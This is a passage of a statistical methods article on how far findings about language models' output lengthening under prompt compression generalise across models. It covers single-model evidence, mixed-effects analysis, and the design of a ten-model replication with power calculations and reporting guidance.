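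Johnson's second study held temperature and the output cap constant, but each service kept its own templates, inference software and any hidden instructions. The "genuine provider effect" that Johnson reports therefore combines the effect of training with that of everything the service did to the request during the weeks of the study. Customers need to know the combined effect because it determines their bill. But it can't show that DeepSeek's training or architecture caused the long outputs, and it may not hold for the same DeepSeek weights on another host.

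## What a result from one model can support

In the second study, Johnson sent DeepSeek-Chat 1,800 requests and calculated an expansion ratio of 17.8 across the three benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.2 to 21.4. That interval covers uncertainty about one model on three sets of prompts, so someone using a different model can't use it to predict how much their outputs would grow.

### Claims that one model can and cannot establish

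| Claim | Example | Is one model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour is possible | A shortened prompt can make an output many times longer | Yes |
| A universal claim is false | Heavy compression does not always double output length | Yes |
| A cause operates in this model under these settings | Cutting the prompt lengthens DeepSeek-Chat's outputs | Yes, with a controlled experiment |
| The behaviour is common | Most models write more when a prompt loses its task | No |
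| The effect has a typical size | Output usually grows about 15-fold | No |
| The behaviour is absent elsewhere | Other companies' models do not do this | No |

One authentic case proves that a behaviour is possible, even in a closed model, whose workings are secret. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for this kind of existence proof and for producing solutions that others can check, such as mathematical proofs. They consider closed models adequate only in principle for measuring how a model usually behaves, because a provider can change the model or the software around it without notice. A customer estimating next month's bill doesn't need so strict a standard, since the customer pays for the whole service. Because an existence proof needs an authentic case, a saved transcript of one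 1,024-token answer to "Write a Python function to solve" would be better proof than Johnson's averages, which conflict with other figures in the same table.

A single exception refutes a universal claim if the measurement is precise enough. In the Claude trial, the confidence interval for the expansion ratio at r = 0.2 ran from 0.70 to 1.44. We can reject the claim that such heavy compression at least doubles average output in every model and on every kind of prompt. We can't reject the claim that output always grows by at least 10%, because 1.10 is inside the interval. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* reports that before the trial, Johnson and Lee registered the hypothesis that heavy compression would change Claude's output length, without predicting a direction. We can't confirm or reject that hypothesis either, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no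 change.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes a causal claim's internal validity (whether the manipulation caused the change) from its external validity (whether the same relationship holds beyond the study). An experiment on DeepSeek-Chat alone can have excellent internal validity, but achieving it takes care because small details of a prompt can have large effects. In one study Lin describes, relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. An experimenter who changed the labels and the dilemma together could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change. Cutting an MBPP prompt creates the same problem because it removes both the task and the instruction to provide only code.

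Runaway outputs are hard to rule out even in the model tested. None of GPT-4o-mini's outputs for 50 shortened HumanEval prompts reached the cap, but if 5.8% of such prompts led to runaway outputs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50. Even a rate that low can more than triple the average output length, as the earlier example of model A showed.

### Why thousands of requests are still a sample of one

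In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described an error he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose that people spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be easier. Testing more people makes the difference more statistically significant, because it is real for those 40 words, but nouns and verbs in general still don't differ. A second experimenter with 40 other words could find the opposite with equal confidence. Both experimenters treated their words as fixed, as if any other words would have given the same result, rather than as a sample.

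In a study of language models, the requests correspond to the people and the model corresponds to the words. We can write what an experimenter measures as

measured log ratio = average over all models + this model's deviation + sampling error

Sending more requests reduces only the sampling error. In Johnson's second study, DeepSeek-Chat's average log ratio was 2.71, or a 15-fold expansion. With a million requests, Johnson could have measured that number almost exactly, but we still couldn't tell from one model whether DeepSeek is typical and the average model is also near 2.7, or DeepSeek is a rare exception and the average is 0.

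Ignoring this kind of variation can badly distort a significance test. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments and found that tests that account for variation among only the people or only the words can, in extreme cases, report a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as they should, or at least half the time at the usual 5% standard.

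The prompts in a study are also only a sample of those it could have used. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, with 500 trials per condition. For lists of 20 items that were either "mango" or "peach", it was right 48% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 30%. Both changes are much larger than the margin of error for 500 trials, which is about 4 percentage points, so Ball and colleagues call such a margin only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. Their evidence comes from one model, so it shows that trivial changes can matter but not how much they matter in other models.

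Johnson's confidence intervals show how much a result can depend on the choice of prompts. For DeepSeek-Chat, the interval is 48.2 to 64.6 on MBPP and 4.1 to 6.5 on HumanEval. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would have reported a fairly narrow range that excludes the result from the other. As Johnson acknowledges, the three repeats of each prompt at temperature 0 mainly check that the output is stable, so 150 requests amount to only 50 independent observations.

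Psychologists and linguists now usually handle Clark's problem with mixed models, which estimate how much results vary both between people and between words. Researchers have begun to do the same for language models. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages and lets the effect of a language or benchmark differ from model to model. Some languages need more tokens per word than others, and *DEPART* predicts that this will affect performance differently across models because their tokenisers penalise different languages. When the analysis assumed one common effect, the opposing effects largely cancelled out and the estimate came close to zero. An average over several models can therefore hide an effect that is real in most of them. Averaging would have caused the same problem in the 2025 compression study, where compression lengthened the answers of two models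 and shortened those of the third.

Researchers who use inferential statistics have to generalise, as the title of Yarkoni's *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* states. A confidence interval is a claim about cases the researcher didn't observe, so the researcher has to decide which cases those are. Yarkoni attributes to the psychologist Lakens the opposing view that experiments test theories instead of generalising from samples. On this view, the hypothesis comes first and the data are used only to test it. That works well when a prediction fails, because one model can refute a theory about all models. When the prediction succeeds in one model, the theory gains much less support, because a theory about that model alone would have predicted the same result.

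### How many models show the effect?

If a share p of all models show an effect, the chance that n independently sampled models all show it is p^n. The smallest share that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all showing the effect | 95% lower limit on the share of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
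| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

After one positive result, the effect may still exist in only one model in twenty, which is the lower limit at 95% confidence. At least five models, without an exception, are needed to support the claim that most models show it. If ten out of ten models show the effect, the lower limit is 74% of models, and a single exception among the ten reduces it to 61%.

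The result also depends on what counts as showing the effect, which the experimenter should decide beforehand. All three models in Johnson's second study wrote more at r = 0.3, which gives a lower limit of 37% for the share of models that would do so. If only a doubling counts, GPT-4o-mini does not qualify because its typical ratio is 1.8, and two models out of three give a lower limit of 14%.

Selective reporting makes the limit meaningless. If one model in twenty shows an effect and a researcher tries ten models, the chance that at least one shows it is 40%. A paper that reported only that model would look as if the researcher had found the effect in the first model tried.

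The calculation also assumes a population of models to sample from. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this, including that companies release only models that do well in their internal tests and that the set of models changes so quickly. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the available models exist because of particular commercial and research interests, so they don't represent the models that developers could build. A buyer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as how many of the 30 models on a certain host show the effect. The buyer can then test a random sample from that list, though the answer will soon be out of date.

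### What three models predict for a fourth

A buyer usually wants to know how large the effect will be in the next model. The log expansion ratios from Johnson's second study, averaged over the three benchmarks, are 2.71 for DeepSeek-Chat, 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.56 for Mistral-Large. Their mean is 1.63, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.1, and their standard deviation s is 1.05. The prediction interval, the range in which we expect the value for one more model to fall, is

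mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own deviation from the average, and 1/n for our uncertainty about that average. For 95% confidence with n = 3, the multiplier t is 4.30, much larger than the familiar 1.96, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. The result is 1.63 ± 5.22, or −3.6 to 6.85. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 0.03 to 950 for the fourth model's expansion ratio.

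The ends of this range are absurd. A ratio of 0.03 would shrink a 33-token answer to one token, and a ratio of 950 is impossible under Johnson's cap unless the original answer is only one token. We can learn almost nothing about the extremes from three models that differ this much. If we knew that the true mean and standard deviation were 1.63 and 1.05, the interval would be 0.65 to 40, so most of the width comes from having so few models. The next model's ratio should have a 50% chance of falling between 1.9 and 14.

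Even the average ratio across all models is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 69, so we can't rule out that compression shortens the typical model's output, although it lengthened the output of all three models Johnson tested. Claude's ratio of 1.03 falls inside the prediction interval, but so would nearly any other result. It also isn't directly comparable with Johnson's three ratios, because the test conditions were so different.

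The interval assumes that the three models are a random sample, but Johnson chose them. It also assumes that log ratios follow a normal curve, which nobody can check with three values. If most models barely react and a few run to the cap, a normal curve is the wrong description. The interval applies only to the same three benchmarks under similar settings, and results for a new model on a new kind of prompt would be even harder to predict.

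The data are doubtful too. The cap cut off many of DeepSeek's outputs, and replacing its MBPP average with the 2,000 tokens that Johnson suggests widens the interval to between 0.016 and 1,800. A more serious problem is that Johnson's table contains impossible standard deviations, so the averages may also be wrong. If they are, the calculation only illustrates how little anyone can predict from three such different models.

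### Why models are not independent

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use many of the same methods, such as GRPO. Some train a model on another model's outputs, as with the distilled models in the tests of repetition loops. Some base a model's design on another's, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two models linked in these ways may react alike to a shortened prompt because of what they share.

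*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how similar two models are by how often they choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Including correct answers would make any two accurate models look similar. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that errors are substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. Part of this correlation could arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't imply similar output lengths.

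The evidence is less settled for open-ended answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier study that found that 25 models gave very similar answers. If the 1,250 answers in the pool showed no trace of which model wrote them, 50 drawn at random would come from about 21.9 models on average. The paper offers this number as a rough benchmark for groups of very similar answers, but warns that such groups aren't random draws. It also finds no support for the earlier study's conclusion that developers need to change training to get more varied answers, because that study showed only that one sampling method failed to add variety. Other sampling methods or prompts might have worked.

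The lower limits in the table above are too high if the models tested are not independent. If ten models come from two families and the members of each family always react alike, the experimenter has effectively tested two models, and the lower limit is 22% instead of 74%.

Real families are less uniform, and YapBench gives an idea of how much. About 44% of the variation in verbosity on that benchmark lies between companies. For such a sample, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent models:

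n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of variation that lies between companies. With ρ = 0.44, OpenAI's 21 entries provide about as much information on the average over all companies as 2.1 models from different companies would. Adding more OpenAI models could never raise that number above 2.3. ρ may be quite different for expansion ratios, and no study has tested enough models from each company to estimate it.

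An analysis can account for links between related models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in several languages, includes separate random effects for the model family, the model and the variant. The analysis then treats variation shared within a family as variation between families, so it doesn't count each model in a large family as an independent confirmation.

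### When one model can stand for others

Dependence between models also helps anyone who can test only one, because they can infer more about that model's close relatives from the result. If all large models converged on the same solutions, a result from one would apply to the rest.

Trott discusses the hypothesis that larger models trained on more data will represent information in increasingly similar ways. In a separate experiment, Trott followed attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, in four sizes of a small open model called Pythia. Each size had nine versions that differed in their random starting values. Heads that draw mainly on the immediately preceding token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every version. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, but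 their location in the model varied much more.

A researcher who had studied one version could therefore have predicted when the heads would appear in the others, but not where. Trott chose this as an easy case, with simple components and models all trained on the same data. DeepSeek-Chat has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the test. Output length is also less likely to converge than these components, because it depends heavily on later training, which each company does differently. Even Alibaba's "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of one small model differed more than twofold in output length.

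Knowing the mechanism behind a finding is a better reason to expect it to carry over than the number of models that show it. For example, top-p sampling can make a repetition loop impossible to leave. This follows from the definition of top-p sampling, so it also holds in models that nobody has tested. But no definition determines how often a model enters a loop, and that rate varied enormously among the models that Chen and Wang tested.

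If ten models expand their outputs for unknown reasons, we can conclude only that at least 74% of similar models probably do so. Knowing the mechanism would let us check whether an eleventh model meets the conditions for it. That check is often impossible with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders can't separate the language model from hidden system prompts, filters and decoding methods, so they can't tell which produced a behaviour. We don't yet have a known mechanism for extending DeepSeek's expansion to other models, because Johnson's three explanations for it are untested.

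### Failure to reproduce and failure to transfer

When a later study of a different model doesn't confirm a finding, the finding may be specific to the original model, or it may be wrong about that model too. To distinguish these possibilities, someone also has to repeat the test on the original model.

| Original model, tested again | New model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Effect appears | The finding transfers to at least one more model |
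| Effect appears | No effect | The models differ |
| No effect | No effect | The first result was wrong, or the service has changed |
| No effect | Effect appears | The effect exists, but the original test or service needs checking |

In Johnson's results on HumanEval, compression shortened DeepSeek-Chat's outputs in the pilot but lengthened them in the main experiment, so the pilot result failed to reproduce under different settings. The difference between DeepSeek-Chat and Claude is at most a failure to transfer from one model to another.

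Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce software-engineering studies and found that results often failed to hold up even without a change of provider. One of the five studies they could run had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the success rate never rose above 56%. Another study had found that adding certain information to a prompt improved GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of code. In the reproduction, the addition still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

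The original results may still have been right, because neither of these two papers specified which model snapshot it used. In a third study, the precision of one method for finding security flaws ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same configuration. The original figure of 75.2% falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include many other figures. Only 43 of the 85 papers in the review compared more than one model. Even if the results of the other 42 were reproduced perfectly, each would support a claim about one model at most.

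*What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 techniques built around language models with single prompts for the same tasks. Each technique came from a different paper at a 2026 software-engineering conference. The study had a language model write each prompt and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the papers had used. By the study's count, the prompt beat 13 of the techniques, had mixed results against nine and lost to 13. One of the 13 wins is arguably mixed, because the technique repaired 86% of the Java programs and the prompt only 66%.

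The results depended heavily on the task. The prompt beat six of nine techniques for generating code but lost to seven of eleven for finding bugs. Techniques that chose among several generated solutions lost to the prompt in all three cases, perhaps because they help newer models less. Techniques that supplied specialised knowledge or facts from program analysis did better against it. The prompt also beat every technique on HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark that may be in the newer models' training data, though it may be in the older models' data too.

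This is only indirect evidence on transfer, because the model and the technique changed together. A technique used with a weaker model can do worse than a better model alone and still improve the better model's results. Salsabil and colleagues came closest to testing this with a second prompt that described the original paper's method. That prompt did better than the plain prompt for 12 papers and worse for 14, with mixed results for nine. But a description is often a poor substitute for the technique, because many of the techniques run other programs, which a single prompt can't do.

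Some findings do seem to transfer between providers. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o work out from tutoring conversations how expert mathematics teachers respond to mistakes. Novice tutors wrote better responses with GPT-4o's guidance than with the experts' own explanations. Cho and colleagues report consistent results with models from other providers, but they also list a sufficiently capable model as a condition for success, so the finding should fail for some weaker models.

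Other findings carry over as a general pattern, but the numbers differ between models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told models how many of their "peers" disagreed with their previous answer and asked for a final one. Models kept their answers under low pressure and switched abruptly once disagreement passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when a minority did. An experimenter who tested both models only with half of the peers disagreeing would probably conclude that GPT-4o-mini gives in to pressure and Gemini 1.5 Flash doesn't.

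## Designing a replication across providers

Anyone retesting Johnson's result first has to decide which models the answer should apply to. There are three sensible choices, and each requires a different sample.

| Target | What to test | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Named models | Those models, with many prompts | Whether these models react differently |
| Current models in general | Many models from many companies | A typical expansion ratio and a range for the next model |
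| One deployment | The model, settings and prompts already in use | A forecast of next month's bill |

This design is meant to support conclusions about current models in general, which is the most demanding goal. A company that only wants to forecast its own bill can skip most of it and send a few hundred of its own prompts, in both full and shortened form, to the model it already uses.

### Ten models from seven companies

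| Company | Recent model | Model from the original studies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | deepseek-flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 | |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| Alibaba | A small open-weight Qwen model, run locally | |

The replication needs the three older models because, without them, a missing effect could mean either that the original result was wrong or that newer models behave differently. Johnson probably tested DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek has retired the old name, so the experimenter must find another host for the model and check that host first. If a company has withdrawn one of the older models, a substitute keeps the total at ten but can't serve as a retest.

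Testing two model generations from each of three companies also shows how much knowing the provider helps predict how a model reacts. If the two OpenAI models differ as much as an OpenAI model and a Google model do, knowing the provider helps little.

The experimenter runs the Qwen model on their own machine and keeps it unchanged during the study. If its outputs become clearly longer between two test dates, something in the experimenter's prompts or software has probably changed. If only a hosted model's outputs become longer, a change in the service is the more likely cause.

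The list of models has to be final before any data come in, or the experimenter could keep the models with striking results and drop the others. In *Lost in Compression*, an audit of prompt compression in ten languages, Lukauskas (2026) fixed the list of additional models before analysing any of their data and disclosed the one later addition.

### Sixty prompts in four conditions

The replication should use prompts that were not in the original study: 15 each from MBPP, HumanEval and GSM8K, plus 15 ordinary work requests. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a paper on psychology experiments, argues that a replication needs new test items as well as new participants, and often more items. Otherwise, a quirk of the original items could produce the same result twice.

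Each of the 15 MBPP prompts needs a differently worded opening, or the cut would leave only one or two distinct fragments.

Every model receives every prompt in four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole prompt | Baseline |
| Cut | The first 30% of the words | Repeats Johnson's method |
| Scattered | A random 30% of the words, in their original order | Tests whether it matters which words remain |
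| Uninstructed | The whole task, without the instruction to give only the answer | Separates losing the instruction from losing the task |

The last condition works only if every full prompt has such an instruction, so the experimenter adds one where the benchmark has none. The scattered condition follows Lukauskas, who compared trained compressors with random deletion and simple truncation at the same length. With GPT-5.4-mini, one of the trained compressors did more damage in other languages than in English, but the simple methods did not, so the effect depended on which words were kept as well as how many.

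The experimenter should also record how much of each prompt actually remains after compression. One compressor in that audit, set to keep 75% of some Chinese texts, returned texts 20% longer than the originals.

Giving each model all four versions of a prompt makes it possible to compare its answers to the same task, which the main comparison in the Claude trial did not do. Johnson and Lee explain in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* that using every instruction in all six conditions would have taken six times as many requests, but they could have kept the number the same by using a sixth of the instructions. They also wanted to prevent one condition from influencing the next, which isn't a problem here because a model keeps no memory between separate requests.

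### Default settings and matched settings

The experiment has two arms that use the same prompts.

| | Default arm | Matched arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Provider's default | Off |
| Temperature | Provider's default | 1 |
| System prompt | None | The same sentence for all |
| Output cap | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Question | What happens to a customer who changes only the prompt? | How much do models differ when their settings are equal? |

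Suppose one model's outputs expand tenfold and another's twofold under default settings, but both expand threefold with matched settings. The gap then comes from the providers' default settings, and a customer could remove it by changing them. If the gap is the same under default and matched settings, the models themselves are the more likely cause, although each service's own template and software could also contribute.

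Some models can't run without reasoning. The experimenter runs these in the matched arm at their lowest effort level and reports their results separately from the matched average.

A temperature of 1 suits more services than 0 does, and it avoids many of the loops some models fall into at 0. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) also advises against changing the temperature just to make results less variable, because the results should describe the model as people use it.

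Retesting the original finding does require a temperature of 0, so a small side test runs at that setting. It gives DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini 50 MBPP prompts in Johnson's wording, each in a full and a cut version. This adds only 200 requests.

### Caps, dates and the order of requests

A cap of 16,384 tokens lets an answer of up to 431 tokens grow 38-fold. Reasoning models may already use more than 431 tokens on full prompts in the default arm, so the results need to include the largest ratio the cap allowed for each model. The cap must also be the same in every condition, which it was not in *CAVEWOMAN*.

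A cap on output length can distort a comparison. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili, either in the original language or after translating them into English. The difference in accuracy between the two approaches changed by up to 57 percentage points depending on the cap.

The results of one run with a high cap can be used to calculate the results for every lower cap. If an output would have L tokens without a cap, its length under a cap of C is the smaller of L and C. Goyal and Ray used this shortcut on stored outputs and then checked it against 540,000 outputs generated under real caps. The average lengths typically differed by less than 0.2% of the cap. The experimenter can therefore calculate the results for Johnson's cap of 1,024 without sending the requests again.

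The shortcut fails if the cap changes how the model writes, as it can on a host that limits reasoning to a share of the cap. The prompt shouldn't mention the cap either. Goyal and Ray always allowed Qwen3-8B 2,048 tokens, but its accuracy on the Thai problems was 63.2% when they told it that it had 128 tokens and 58.1% when they told it that it had 2,048. Their other three tests showed no clear effect, but leaving the number out has no downside.

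The experimenter sends each request once on each of three dates, at least a week apart. Ten models, 60 prompts, four conditions, three dates and two arms make 14,400 requests in total. The experimenter pins a dated model snapshot wherever one exists and stores the settings, the stop reason and any configuration identifier with every output.

The order of the requests should be random. Otherwise a change during the run, such as the decline in answer quality in Johnson's first study, could look like an effect of compression. When the credit ran out in the Claude trial, 69% of the shortest third of instructions had succeeded, compared with 19% of the middle third and 1.5% of the longest. In a random order, about 30% of each third would have succeeded.

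The best arrangement is to group the four versions of a prompt for one model, shuffle the versions within each group, and then shuffle the groups. If the run stops early, the experimenter loses complete comparisons from a random selection of models and prompts.

Budgeting for the worst case prevents such a loss. If all 14,400 outputs reached the cap, they would cost about $3,500 at $15 per million tokens, the price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trial. At an average of 1,500 tokens, they would cost about $320. The whole Claude trial would have cost only about $15, judging by the average cost of its successful requests.

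### The analysis

For model i and prompt j, the analysis splits the logarithm of the output length L into these parts:

ln L = μ + m_i + p_j + g_ij + x × (β + b_i + w_j + h_ij) + e

The first four terms describe answers to full prompts. They are the overall average μ, the model's usual deviation m_i, the prompt's deviation p_j, and any further deviation g_ij specific to this model on this prompt. The variable x is 0 for the full prompt and 1 for the changed one, so the bracket contains the effect of the change. That effect consists of an average β and parts specific to the model (b_i), the prompt (w_j), and the pair (h_ij). The last term, e, is chance variation between runs.

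Subtracting the full-prompt value from the changed-prompt value removes the first four terms:

d_ij = β + b_i + w_j + u_ij

Here u_ij combines h_ij with the remaining chance variation. The typical expansion ratio is e^β, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, and model i's own ratio is e^(β + b_i). The standard deviation of b_i is τ, the between-model spread that determines how well the finding carries over. Each of the three changed conditions has its own β and τ.

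The lme4 package for the statistics program R can fit this with the formula `log(length) ~ condition + (condition | model) + (condition | prompt) + (condition | model:prompt)`. Adding the date shows whether lengths shifted during the study. If the study is only about the ten named models, `condition * model` replaces the first two terms, which estimates the effect of the condition on each model separately instead of treating the models as a sample.

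Including terms for individual prompts can make comparisons between models more precise. Mandujano Reyes compared the accuracy of six models on the same 1,497 questions. The standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points when the analysis included a term for the subject but not for the individual question. Adding a term for the question lowered it to 1.30.

The two terms that let the condition's effect vary, b_i and w_j, matter even more. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering such terms whenever the condition changes within the same items. It also cites a warning that simple standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

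Repeating each request can separate a model's particular reaction to a prompt from chance. *DEPART* had to leave out a term for this reaction because it had only one result for each combination of model, benchmark and language. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) has terms for provider and prompt but none for their combinations, and it warns against reading the remaining variation as pure noise between repeats.

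The analysis can also test explanations. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* measures how much the variation in models' reactions to different languages shrinks once the analysis includes features of those languages. An experimenter could similarly add each model's usual answer length and see how much τ falls. Ten models are enough to test one or two such features, but not many.

Taking logarithms of output lengths gives little weight to a few very long outputs, so the analysis also has to compare the share of outputs that reach the length cap and the ratio of mean lengths.

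### Why more models help more than more prompts

If each of K models gets its own J prompts, the variance of the estimated average effect is

τ²/K + σ²/(KJ)

σ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts within one model. More prompts reduce only the second part. The estimate τ = 1.05 comes from Johnson's three models, but σ = 0.8 is an assumption because Johnson published no results for individual requests.

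When all models share the same prompts, the estimate has an additional term:

τ²/K + ω²/J + σ²/(KJ)

The new symbol ω is the standard deviation of w_j, the part of a prompt's effect that all models share, and σ now covers only u_ij. If the sample happens to contain unusually vulnerable prompts, every model reacts more strongly, and adding models doesn't correct that. The table uses ω = 0.5, slightly more than the spread of 0.42 between Johnson's three benchmarks. All four rows have 150 model-prompt pairs.

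| Models × prompts | Standard error, separate prompts | Standard error, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 150 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 × 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 × 15 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 30 × 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With three models, the 95% confidence interval for the typical ratio runs from about a fourteenth of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With ten models and 15 shared prompts each, it runs from less than half the estimate to slightly more than double. Even unlimited prompts would leave the standard error for three models at 0.61, and treating the 150 pairs as independent would give 0.11, less than a fifth of the correct value.

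The full design has 60 shared prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.34. Using 60 prompts instead of 15 hardly improves the precision of the average over all models, but it makes comparisons between individual models twice as precise. Sharing the prompts also helps these comparisons, because w_j affects both models equally and cancels out.

These figures depend on the assumed spreads. The estimate of τ comes from only three models, so the true value could lie anywhere between about 0.55 and 6.6. Models from the same company may also react alike, in which case the ten models provide slightly less information than ten independent ones. The experimenter should therefore recalculate the standard error after the first test date and add models if τ is much larger than expected. The plan has to specify this rule in advance and base it only on the spread, not on whether the result looks promising.

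### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

An expansion finding can be confirmed in direction without being confirmed in size, so each needs its own criterion. With ten models, a standard error of 0.34 and one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, which look only for an increase, the results would have to look like this:

| Claim about the typical model | Typical ratio the study has to find |
|---|---|
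| Outputs get longer | More than 1.9 |
| Outputs at least double | More than 3.7 |

If the true typical ratio is 5.1, the average in Johnson's second study, the experiment has roughly an 80% chance of confirming at least a doubling. It would probably not detect a true ratio of 1.5.

The plan should name a test for each kind of prompt and each arm, with a correction for multiple tests. Tests fixed in advance can still miss an effect. Goyal and Ray fixed their first set at a cap of 1,024 tokens and found nothing, because the models had nearly all finished answering by that point. At lower caps, the effect they were looking for reached 38.9 percentage points. They then fixed a second set of tests that covered the lower caps and confirmed the effect on new data.

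Showing that a model's outputs do *not* expand takes a different test, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small, as in the Claude trial. The experimenter sets a margin, the smallest expansion that would matter, and tests whether the data rule out an expansion that large. To claim that length stays the same, the experimenter must also rule out a shortening of similar size. Goyal and Ray did this with a margin of five percentage points in either direction.

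For a customer, the obvious margin is the break-even ratio, at which longer outputs cancel the saving from a shorter prompt. The last column shows roughly how many prompts to run on one model for an 80% chance that it passes the test if its true ratio is exactly 1.

| Use | Prompt and answer in tokens | Share kept | Output-to-input price ratio | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
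| Claude trial | 107 and 916 | 20% | 5 | 1.019 | 11,500 |
| Short coding question | 30 and 20 | 30% | 6 | 1.175 | 150 |
| Summary of a long document | 10,000 and 500 | 30% | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |

For tasks like those in the Claude trial, almost no experiment could show that heavy compression is financially safe. The 60 prompts in this design are also too few for the short coding question. For the summary, three prompts would satisfy the formula but could easily miss rare runaways. A replication would need 59 prompts with no runaways to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such prompts cause one.

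The numbers of prompts are based on the spread of the logarithms, but a bill depends on mean length, so the test itself should use the ratio of means. A bootstrap can estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 60 prompts and recalculating the ratio.

### Significant in one model but not in another

An effect that is significant in only one of two models does not establish that the models differ. For example, the Lukauskas audit measured how much more compression reduced a passage's usefulness in nine other languages than in English. When one compressor kept a third of the text, the average gap was 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.27 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The gap was significant in eight of the nine languages for Claude but in only two for Mistral. Claude had answered 300 questions per language and Mistral 150, so at least part of this contrast comes from sample size.

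The right test is of the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects. Suppose the logarithm of the expansion ratio is 0.50 for model A and 0.30 for model B, each with a standard error of 0.20. A's effect is significant because it is 2.5 times its standard error, and B's isn't because it is only 1.5 times. The difference between them is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so the data give no good reason to think that A and B differ.

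With shared prompts, the experimenter can calculate the difference for each prompt and average the results:

D_j = d_Aj − d_Bj

With 60 prompts and σ = 0.8, the standard error of the average is about 0.15, so the experiment could detect that one model's outputs expand about 1.35 times as much as another's. A real eightfold difference, like the one Johnson's second study suggests between DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, would be easy to detect.

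Ten models make 45 pairs, and some pairs will appear to differ by chance. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. The remedy is to first test whether the models differ at all, then compare pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. In the real data on six models, this reduced the number of significant pairs from five to three.

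Whether two models appear to differ can also depend on whether researchers analyze the logarithm of length or the token count. Suppose shortening a prompt adds the same number of tokens to a short answer from one model and a long answer from another. Researchers would find a large interaction between prompt and model using logarithms, but none using token counts. They should name one as the main measure in the plan and report the results for both.

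### What to report for each model

A reader should be able to recalculate every comparison from a table with one row per model and condition:

- The exact model name, snapshot, host, dates and settings.
- How many requests went out, succeeded, failed or ended in a refusal.
- The share of outputs at the cap and the largest ratio the cap allowed.
- The mean, median and 95th percentile of length in billed tokens, and the mean in visible characters.
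- The expansion ratio with its confidence interval, calculated from means and from logarithms.
- The share of answers that are correct.

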